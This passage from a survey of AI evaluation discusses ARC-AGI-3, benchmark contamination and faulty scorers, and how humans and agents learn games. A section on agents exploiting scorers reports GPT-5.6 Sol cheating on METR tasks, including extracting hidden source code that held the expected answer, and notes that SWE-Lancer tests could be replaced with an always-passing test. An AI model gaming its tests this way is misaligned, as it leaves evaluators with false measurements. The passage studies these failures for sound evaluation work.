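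The examples are impressive, but ARC Prize does not report how often the notes contained correct rules, or whether Astra's play depended on them. An evaluator could test that dependence by reversing one rule in the notes and seeing whether Astra's next moves change, much as Li's team altered the activity inside Othello-GPT. The notes also seem to have left something out. Astra's best score was 37 points lower in the Standard harness, where the model has to rely heavily on its notes, than with the Provider Adapter.

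Stronger evidence comes from runs in PRO-LONG, where Astra could write code. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra wrote three programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, then used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. A program that correctly predicts a patrol in a new position contains a rule about patrols, whatever the agent's notes look like.

Astra is unlikely to have scored 99.9% by repeating known solutions, because the games were not public. No fixed routine could have won so many different levels, and random play would have won almost none. In its run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It must have found out enough about each game during the test to plan well in it.

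However, the score does not measure how complete that knowledge was. An agent needs to understand only the mechanics that matter for winning, and in ARC-AGI-3 it never has to pursue a different goal in a level it has already solved. The score also does not distinguish an agent that carries a rule forward from one that quickly rediscovers it on every level. An evaluator could separate them by starting some agents at a late level and comparing them with agents that had played the earlier ones.

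The games are also more predictable and limited than most real tasks. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics involve no chance and that every game has a definite goal. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

It is also unclear how much Astra learned about this kind of game in training. Withholding the test games prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer could still train it on huge numbers of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened, deliberately or not, with the foundation's earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This training could teach a model useful general habits, such as trying each action once, and which game mechanics to expect. The model's skill would be real, but the games would be more familiar to it than they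 appear.

Some evidence suggests that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, was trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its official ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.2% with its results on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it recognised them rather than discovering them. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

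## Audits of coding and computer-use benchmarks

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 could invent their own rules. A test of whether an agent can repair software or use a website has to resemble real work, so its designers often take tasks from public sources that models may have trained on. They also need a program that can recognise good work. Researchers who audit these benchmarks inspect the tasks, the scoring and the agents' answers, and they find three kinds of fault:

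- the model has seen the task or its answer (contamination)
- the scorer accepts work that does not do the task
- the scorer rejects work that does

Contamination and lenient scoring make a score too high, while strict scoring makes it too low.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, has had the most scrutiny. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes from a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) that a developer later resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to pass all of the tests, which it does not see. Some tests check that the change resolves the issue, and others check that it has not broken anything else.

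### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

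In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue did not specify. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The original developer named a function `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue did not mention. For example, an issue from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests check all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

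The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for o3. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If those 82 were impossible to solve without knowing the answer, an agent that didn't know the answers could score at most 83.6%, and the best agents were already close to that. Choosing problems that o3 failed was a good way to find strict tests but would have missed most lenient ones, because lenient tests make a problem easier to pass.

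OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

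The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 70%, so the best agent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests that accept incomplete fixes, but the AI agents reviewing the benchmark considered this the main fault in only 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Neither figure is enough to explain the 10.3 points above 70%. In the other broken tasks it passed, the agent must have guessed or already known what the tests required.

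### Problems that models have seen

There is direct evidence that models had memorised some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning referred to Django, the web framework involved, adding such a parameter around version 4.1. Strict tests therefore favour models that have memorised the original fix.

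OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change to Django's rule for valid usernames when given only the problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reproduced other fixes in similar detail. OpenAI gives examples rather than a count, so this shows that contamination exists but not how common it is.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for contamination across the whole benchmark. They gave ten models the text of each issue and the name of the project, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed to change. The table shows the percentage of issues for which o3 named a correct file. The last column leaves out issues whose text contained file paths or import statements.

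| Source of the issues | All issues | No paths in the text |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 |
| Other problems in the original SWE-bench | 69 | 63 |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59 | 50 |
| Other popular Python projects | 55 | 47 |

(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest accuracy on other projects, slightly less than its own chart shows.)

A model can name the right file without having memorised the issue, for example by knowing Django well enough to guess where the username rules are. Comparing older and newer issues from the same projects is therefore the most informative test, because general knowledge of a project should help with both. When the issue text contained no file paths, o3's accuracy was 13 points lower on the newer issues than on the older ones outside the Verified set. Accuracy was slightly lower still on other projects, but that could have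 other causes, such as larger projects having more files to choose from.

Liang and colleagues also removed functions from the code and asked models to write the missing functions. They measured the share of five-token sequences (tokens are words or parts of words) that matched the original fix. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% matched on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. Given only the code just before a change, the same model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified problems. This figure is harder to interpret because a passage can be a single line and there is no comparable figure for newer issues.

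These experiments show what models remember, but not how much remembering helps them solve problems. To measure that, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made surface changes to SWE-bench Verified. It reworded the issues, renamed each project's files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. Software then restored the original names in the agent's work before running the tests.

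| Model | Original, % solved | Disguised, % solved | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 75% |

Gemini's row covers only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of contamination, so its loss is probably larger than it would be on the full set.

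Of the changes Chen and colleagues tested separately, renaming had the largest effect. The agents also needed 62% to 116% more actions on the disguised problems, and the two whose actions the team analysed spent over four fifths of the extra ones exploring the code. On one Django problem, an agent still arrived at the same fix without the familiar names that had helped it find the right place, but it took 217 actions instead of 37.

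The new names might simply be harder to work with, since "LedgerSuite" is a poor description of a set of database queries. As a control, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. The equal scores are weaker evidence than they look, because losing the same proportion of its score as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant solving only four or five fewer problems, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size. The number of actions is more convincing, because the disguise increased it by only 8% on the new problems, compared with 76% on the old ones.

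### Scorers that accept unfinished work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for benchmarks that distinguishes two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill the task is supposed to test. A task that an agent can complete from memory lacks task validity, even if the scorer is perfect. *Outcome validity* means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A benchmark lacks outcome validity if, for example, a test rejects every function not named `get_annotation`. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper assessed, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

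The most striking example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests. In 38% of its airline tasks, the request is intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent passes these tasks if the booking database is unchanged at the end. An agent that only returns empty responses therefore passes all of them and scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The GPT-4o agent may still have known more about airline rules, because it could pass tasks that required changing a booking and the empty agent could not. An evaluator would have to check which tasks each agent passed, because the total scores do not show this.

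Other scorers had different gaps:

- In SWE-Lancer, a collection of programming jobs, an agent could replace the test files with a test that always passes and score 100%.
- In CVE-Bench, where agents attack websites, the scorer looked for a certain command in the database log without checking that the command had run. This raised scores by 32.5 percentage points until Zhu and colleagues fixed it.
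- In KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics chips, the tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or its layout in memory. They overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 points.

SWE-bench Verified also has lenient tests. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others in which incorrect fixes passed the tests for 5.2% of the benchmark's problems. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places wrong.

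Audits of computer-use benchmarks have found some errors that raise scores and others that lower them. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, accepted an empty reply to some questions whose correct answer was "N/A". Together with other faults, this inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. OSWorld's scores were too low because some of its tasks used live websites. When the sites changed, the scorer looked for parts of pages that no longer existed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 points. That figure looks more like an upper limit, because 13 is 28% of 46, and the agent would have lost that much only if it would otherwise have passed every broken task. ICLWorld avoids the problem of changing websites by using environments built for the benchmark.

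### Agents that exploit the scorer

An agent can also get the answer during the test. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

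METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

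The estimates differ so much because a cheating attempt does not show whether the model could have completed the task properly, and scoring it as either a success or a failure assumes an answer. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. Rewording them could therefore change the measured horizon even if the model's skill stayed the same.

### Scores on fresh and private tasks

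Audits can show that a score is unreliable evidence of a skill, but not that the agent lacks the skill, because a model that memorized a fix might have been able to find it anyway. The only way to find out is to test the model on tasks whose solutions it cannot have seen.

Strong agents still do well on tasks written specifically for a benchmark. DeepSWE has 113 such tasks, which were never added to the projects they concern, so recall of published fixes cannot explain scores on it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) reports that four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE. These scores are not far below the 80.9% that the best earlier model reached on SWE-bench Verified, although the models and tasks differ.

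Vrdoljak and colleagues also built their own benchmark of 100 unpublished tasks, 76 of which they keep private. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and Astra 63.7%. These scores include partial credit, and only about a quarter of the two models' attempts earned full marks. Toptal, the company that produced the work, supplies the kind of experts who wrote the tasks, so it has an interest in showing that such tasks are valuable. But the team did check that each scorer gave full marks to a correct solution and none to unchanged code.

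A model can score lower on fresh tasks for reasons other than contamination. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored above 71% on DeepSWE but only 32.5% on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Both benchmarks had new solutions, so the difference must come from other factors, such as scoring, the harness and task difficulty. Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that current models found hard.

Results can also be much worse. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro-preview, the best of the four models in its main comparison, solved none of 19 DeepSWE tasks. Only these tasks suited the study's method, and all of them were requests for new features. With so few tasks, an agent with a 15% chance of solving each one would still fail all 19 about one time in twenty. Even so, the model is unlikely to have been able to score near 70% on tasks of this kind in the harness used.

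Comparing public and private tasks within one benchmark avoids some of these differences. *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, tested eleven agents on both. Their success rates on the two sets differed by 2.7 points on average, and the agents ranked similarly on both (a correlation of 0.82). The benchmark was new, so the models had little chance to train on its public tasks, and the small gap mainly shows that the two sets are about equally hard. If the gap widened with newer models, that would suggest contamination.

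Even private tasks usually concern public software. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that models have probably trained on the code of the projects in their study. An agent cannot solve a new task in a familiar project by recalling a published fix, but it can still rely on what it remembers about the project's files and names. That knowledge is useful to someone who works on Django, but it would help less in a company's private code, where the agent would have to explore as the agents in Chen and colleagues' disguised projects did.

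## How human learners differ from learned policies

An agent that remembers the names in a project like Django has a head start on fixing its bugs. People have a similar head start in a new game, because they already know what keys, ladders and monsters usually do. Someone who plays well right away may therefore have learned very little from the game itself.

### What people know before they start

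Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured this head start by removing parts of it. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They also made versions that each hid or changed something players might rely on. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal. The table gives the averages.

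| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures resembling platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
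| Objects are plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are missing at once | 20 | 40 |

Except for the version with unusual ladders, these versions change only how the game looks, and the moves that win the original still work. Yet people took two to eleven times longer to finish them. In the original, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 people did when both were drawn as plain blocks. Players of the original had evidently used the pictures to decide where to go first.

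People also carried knowledge from one part of the game to the next if the game's appearance allowed it. With the misleading textures, they were slow at first but climbed quickly once they knew which texture marked a ladder. When every ladder looked different, they were still slow near the end.

The version of the game without any visual clues was so frustrating that many people gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment for finishing from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish it only by memorising it. So people can also rely on replaying memorised moves when nothing in a game helps them understand it.

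Replacing a game's ordinary pictures with meaningless textures slowed people but not a trained agent. Dubey and colleagues compared them on a small game because the agent couldn't solve the larger one. People finished it in about 3,000 actions with the ordinary pictures and 6,500 with the textures. The agent, which got extra reward for exploring, needed about 4 million actions for either version. In further tests, it did about equally well when the objects were plain blocks, when there were decoys and when textures filled the empty space. Only when similar things no longer looked alike did it need nearly twice as many actions, perhaps because its type of network processes similar patches of an image in the same way.

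The agent learned each version from scratch, so its results do not show that it was more robust than people to changes in appearance. By contrast, the Atari agents that failed when a paddle turned red had first learned the game with the old colour. Each person in the study by Dubey and colleagues also played only one version, so the experiment measures the prior knowledge people bring to a game rather than how well they transfer what they learn in it.

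Language models, like people, bring outside knowledge to a game. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared 144 completed human playthroughs of the public ARC-AGI-3 games with 119 successful runs by models in three harnesses, including Schema. The people thought aloud as they played. They made analogies to things outside the game in 26% of their games, and the models in 22% of theirs. One person took an object for a teleporting pipe from the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. One model compared a game to peg solitaire. The models correctly anticipated between 7% and 11% of the rules before seeing them operate, compared with 4% for people. Some outside knowledge evidently helped, despite the designers' precautions.

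### A program that learns games as theories

People learn new games quickly even when the pictures mean nothing. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) had 300 people each play six simple video games from a set of 90. Each game had four to six levels and 20 players. Every object was a block of a single colour, and the colours were different for each player. People still generally finished within 1,000 actions. Similarly, in an earlier study by Tsividis and others (2017), people played Atari games competently after a few minutes.

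Tsividis and colleagues suggest that people learn this fast because they look for a theory of the game, made up of objects, what happens when they touch, and what wins or loses. They built a program called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent) that works this way. It receives a list of the objects and their positions instead of an image. A theory in EMPA has three parts:

- how each kind of object moves, for example whether it stands still, moves at random or chases the player
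- what happens when two kinds of object touch, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other
- which kind of object has to disappear from the screen for the player to win or lose

With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories. EMPA judges them by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*θ* | *s*, *a*) ∝ *p*(*s* | *θ*, *a*) *p*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is a theory, *s* is everything EMPA has observed and *a* is every action it has taken. All theories start equally probable, so the best theory is the one that makes the observed events most likely. If a block vanishes when the player touches it, any theory in which the player would have bounced off it becomes less probable.

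EMPA explores by looking for contacts it has not yet seen. In the key-and-door grid, it would plan a trip to the key just because it had never touched one. These trips can be long, and if the only untouched object is behind a row of moving cars, EMPA works out how to cross. An agent that explores by random moves would almost never get there.

To plan, EMPA uses its most probable theory as a simulator and searches through imagined series of moves. Many of these games give no reward until the player wins, which would leave the search without guidance. EMPA therefore values each imagined state *s* by adding up three rewards of its own:

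*V*(*s*) = *R*<sub>goal</sub> + *R*<sub>subgoal</sub> + *R*<sub>progress</sub>

EMPA plans using three kinds of reward. The first is for reaching a goal, which can be winning or seeing a new contact between objects. The second is for steps on the way, such as picking up the key that opens the exit, and the third is for getting closer to a goal or one of these steps. EMPA plans far ahead when the game is predictable and only a few moves ahead when objects move fast.

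Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

*κ* = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

Efficiency is the fraction of a game's levels completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. A player who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. One who completes two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times lower. EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard method that learns action values with a neural network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient in 45.

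Each new level in these games tests transfer because it has a new layout but keeps the same objects and rules. People and EMPA often wandered widely on early levels and went straight to the useful objects on later ones. In Butterflies, where the player has to catch butterflies before they reach all the cocoons, DDQN completed four levels within as few as 20,000 steps, but a small difference in the obstacles kept it from completing the fifth within a million steps. EMPA completed all five within 1,000 steps.

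However, much of the gap between people and DDQN comes from what they know at the start. DDQN is still pressing buttons at random during its first 1,000 actions, by which time most people have finished. EMPA also started with useful knowledge. It expresses its theories in the language the designers used to write the games' rules, so the true rules were always among the possibilities it considered. Tsividis and colleagues say it remains open whether the approach would work where the language fits the rules less closely. Their result shows that an agent can learn a game as fast as people do if it has suitable prior knowledge and explores well. Without its method of exploring, EMPA failed at many games despite having the same prior knowledge.

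The result is weaker evidence that people think like EMPA. People and EMPA both took short, direct paths to objects and touched deadly ones only a few times, whereas DDQN touched them hundreds or thousands of times. But EMPA often kept looking for other ways to win after finding one, while people tended to assume that one was enough.

EMPA also assumes that objects of the same kind always behave the same way. If a new level swapped the colours of a harmless block and a deadly one, EMPA would presumably walk into the deadly block, like the colour-follower at the locked door. Unlike the colour-follower, EMPA could work out a better theory from the collision.

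### New goals in a familiar game

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and others argue that people playing Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes, can pursue goals they have never practised. They expect a competent player to do this with little or no further learning, which they find hard to imagine unless the player has a model of the game that can be combined with any new reward and used immediately for planning.

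Lake and others call this a conjecture and did not test it. It is plausible, since anyone who has played a game for an hour can probably think of a way to lose it quickly. But part of the argument is too strong, because an agent with only a successor representation can also respond at once to some new rewards. More unusual goals are harder to explain with a successor representation. Tsividis and colleagues suggest that a child might decide to show somebody how a game works by touching each type of object exactly once. The value of touching an object then depends on what the child has already touched, so a fixed reward for each place or object isn't enough. EMPA's design would make it easy to set such goals, but Tsividis and colleagues left this for future work.

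People do not always seem to plan with a full model. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapt better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, so people probably rely partly on stored expectations about where their choices lead, and these expectations can be out of date.

People's expectations about a game's goal can also mislead them. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' choice was sensible, since nothing on the screen hinted at the hidden rewards, but it relied on a shortcut they had learned from other games.

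### Trying something different

Li and colleagues recruited college students to play the games in Learn2Play Bench, with 21 to 30 students per game. The students used the same text interface as the agents, and the researchers identified the players with the highest single scores in each game.

The best three players in each game varied their approach more than the agents did. Li and colleagues scored how similar the actions were in consecutive attempts, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The average was 0.54 for these players and 0.66 for agents built on Claude Opus 5. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, the players reached a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. Li and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to change strategy, while agents repeat what has worked reasonably well.

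The 33% is 13 of 39 setbacks and the 22% is 52 of 238, so the difference of 11.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 8. It would be compatible with no real difference even if every setback were independent, and many came from the same person or run. The selection also favours people, because a player gets into the top three by reaching a very high score at some point, which makes new personal bests more likely. Li and colleagues counted all the agents' runs. One of the six agent methods also kept no memory between attempts, so it could not have changed its approach because of a setback. The difference in similarity rests on more data (150 pairs of attempts by people and 918 by agents), but the same selection affects it, and both comparisons cover only games where the instance stays the same.

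The choice of players affects the overall scores even more. The table uses the benchmark's usual scale.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Best three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.54 |
| All eligible people | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.72 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
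| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.83 |

The first row shows the best player in each game, who may be a different person each time. Even if 25 people were equally skilled and their scores differed only by luck, the best of them would typically score about two standard deviations above the average. The agents' figures are averages over three runs, with no such selection. The average student did worse than ten of the eleven models in OpenCode, on both the best attempt and the average one. The claim that people beat agents at these games is therefore true only of the best people's best attempts.

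People and agents were also good at different games. The best person beat Opus 5.5 in GemForge, where success depends on finding new combinations of gems. Opus 5.5 did better in Model Auditor, where the player tests a machine and predicts its output. Agents could write programs to work out the machine's rule, which the students were not allowed to do. The two best students in that game almost stopped testing the machine after a few attempts. One made 40 tests in the first attempt, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the fifth. They may have been tired or frustrated, or thought they already knew the answer.

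In the think-aloud study, a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the purpose of each stretch of play from what the players said and did, and researchers checked samples of its work. Of people's information-gathering actions, 49% tested a particular idea and 41% explored something unfamiliar without a definite idea. For the models that played, the figures were 49% and 11%. Liu and colleagues conclude that people more often explore just to see what happens. However, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled another 36% of the models' information-gathering actions as mixed, and almost none of the people's, so the labelling may explain part of the difference.

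People described rules more loosely than the models did, leaving out details of a rule in half of their games, compared with only 14% of the models' runs. One player, for example, said that an enemy followed their path but not how far behind it stayed. In one run, a model recorded the exact rows an enemy visited and the eight moves it took to return. A rough description was often enough for people to make a plan, such as leading the enemy on a detour. But a theory written as a program, as in Schema, has to specify exactly how far things move, so the difference may come from the harness rather than from how models learn.

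People also took more actions to show that they understood a rule, averaging 91 after it first took effect, compared with 24 for the models. But people were told to prioritize detailed commentary over speed, and they may have understood a rule well before they mentioned it. The models' harnesses also came from developers who could study these same public games. The gap is probably real, but these figures exaggerate how much faster the models learn.

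Liu and colleagues recorded 15 cases in which a person settled on a wrong rule, compared with 593 for the models. People and models each eventually corrected about three quarters of their wrong rules. People may have settled on more wrong rules than the study recorded, because the models wrote down their beliefs in notes and code, where errors are easy to find. The study also includes only games that people finished, so it leaves out anyone whose wrong rule stopped them from winning.

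### Which people set the human standard

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but this does not mean that each person can solve them all. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, about ten people tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. It sent the other games back to their developers for changes.

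ARC Prize recorded 342 attempts by people at the benchmark's 25 public games, which are its easier ones. ARC Prize's figures for each game add up to 145 complete solutions, or 42% of attempts. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

A rule of two successes in ten can let through games that most people would fail. If only one person in ten could solve a game, at least two of the ten testers would still have a 26% chance of solving it. The foundation tested 414 candidates, so a few such games could well be among the 135 it kept.

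The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed it, so on the last level of bp35 it comes from only two of 14 people. A model, however, scores zero on a level it fails. A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical participant would get. In a forum post, momom2 objects that the foundation chose its measures to guarantee high human scores and calls this "basically p-hacking", or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The scoring does favor people, but the accusation goes too far, because the foundation states its rules openly and publishes the public games' recordings. AutumnBench's scoring favors people in a similar way.

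This bias makes GPT-6 Astra's result more impressive. With the Provider Adapter, Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reports that it needed 52% fewer actions per level on average. These figures do not apply to the Standard harness, where Astra scored much lower and so must have fallen well short of the baseline on many levels.

The comparison counts only actions, however, and not the time or effort spent choosing them. Astra can reason at length before each move, whereas people had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and may find it easier to press a key and see what happens. The foundation paid people a $5 bonus for each game they solved and nothing extra for using few actions, though some restarted levels to improve their efficiency. If people had known that every move counted, they would probably have made fewer. Astra's result shows that it can learn these games with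 fewer actions than people normally use, but not that people need that many.

### Differences in pay, tools and past experience

Payment affects how hard people try. ARC Prize paid people $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus the bonuses. It excluded some who rushed through many games, apparently because they had misunderstood how the bonuses worked. Li and colleagues offered extra money for the highest scores. In the think-aloud study, people had to finish a practice game before they could take part, and giving up on a game ended the session. Each of these arrangements produces a group that is more motivated or more capable than people in general. That is reasonable for finding out what people can do, but the fair comparison is then with a model's better runs rather than its average.

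The tools also differ. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. The Provider Adapter doesn't give a model a code interpreter either, only a way to remember more. People can remember their own reasoning without software, so this harness may allow a fairer comparison with them. When Astra played in PRO-LONG and wrote its own search programs, ARC Prize described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, so the right comparison there would be a person with a laptop.

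Past experience is the hardest difference to remove. A twenty-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours and has spent many of them looking at objects, moving around and perhaps playing video games. An agent like DDQN starts with none of this experience, so counting only the actions within the new game includes all of its learning but almost none of the person's. A language model is more like the person in this respect, because it has already trained on a vast amount of text, which may include descriptions of thousands of games.

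In the hardest version of Dubey and colleagues' game, which removed the visual clues, people took 20 minutes instead of 1.8. They made about 3,000 actions a minute in the smaller game, and at that rate 20 minutes would be around 60,000 actions. The agent needed 4 million for a smaller, easier game. By this rough estimate, preventing people from using much of what they know about how games look narrowed the gap but left it very wide. The players still had advantages the agent lacked at the start, because they knew how gravity works and what the arrow keys do, and could reason about what they saw.

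None of these studies compares how well people and language models transfer what they learn within a game. Li and colleagues report a same-instance control for agents but not for people. ARC Prize let each person play a game only once, and its later levels add new rules as well as new layouts. The clearest evidence about people comes from two other studies. Tsividis and colleagues used games whose rules stayed the same from level to level. In the study of altered Atari games, people mostly did better than in the originals, while the trained agents often did worse. Both studies compared people with agents trained on individual games, so they cannot show whether people still transfer better than a model like Astra.

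## How to design an evaluation that tests transfer

Suppose an online shop trains an AI agent to handle return requests. The shop accepts returns requested within 30 days of delivery, but nobody tells the agent this. The agent practises on past requests, finds out after each one whether it decided correctly, and eventually scores 95%. To test what it has learned, an evaluator should first write down the intended rule and any other pattern that would have earned about the same score.

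Suppose a store accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but an agent counts from the order date. Most parcels arrive quickly, so the two dates might lead to different decisions in only 5% of requests. The agent would then score about 95% on a random sample of new requests despite using the wrong date. To detect this shortcut, the evaluator has to write requests for which the two dates give different answers. For example, if a customer ordered 35 days ago and received the parcel 25 days ago, an agent that applies the rule would accept the return, but one that counts from the order date would refuse it. On ten requests like this, the first agent would get all ten right and the second would get none. Guessing would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tests.

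The evaluator can then list which changes should alter the decisions of an agent that has learned the rule and which should not.

| Change | Agent that knows the rule | What a mistake would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Another product, customer or wording | Decides as before | It judges by the product or the customer's tone |
| A new page layout | Decides as before | It memorised positions on the page |
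| The order moves from 29 to 35 days ago, with delivery still 25 days ago | Still accepts | It counts from the order |
| The delivery moves from 29 to 31 days ago | Refuses instead of accepting | It does not use the delivery date |
| The shop announces a new limit of 14 days | Refuses a request after 20 days | It keeps applying the old rule |

An evaluation needs both changes that leave the correct action the same and changes that alter it. An agent that accepts every return would pass any test that only changed the appearance of acceptable requests, just as robot policies that ignored their instructions passed tests that only rephrased those instructions.

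### Appearance, controls and rules

Luo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of transfer in games, according to what changes:

- *appearance*: the agent has to recognise familiar things that look different
- *controls*: the agent has to get the same results through different actions or with different timing
- *rules*: the agent has to choose well when the objectives, the permitted actions or their results are different

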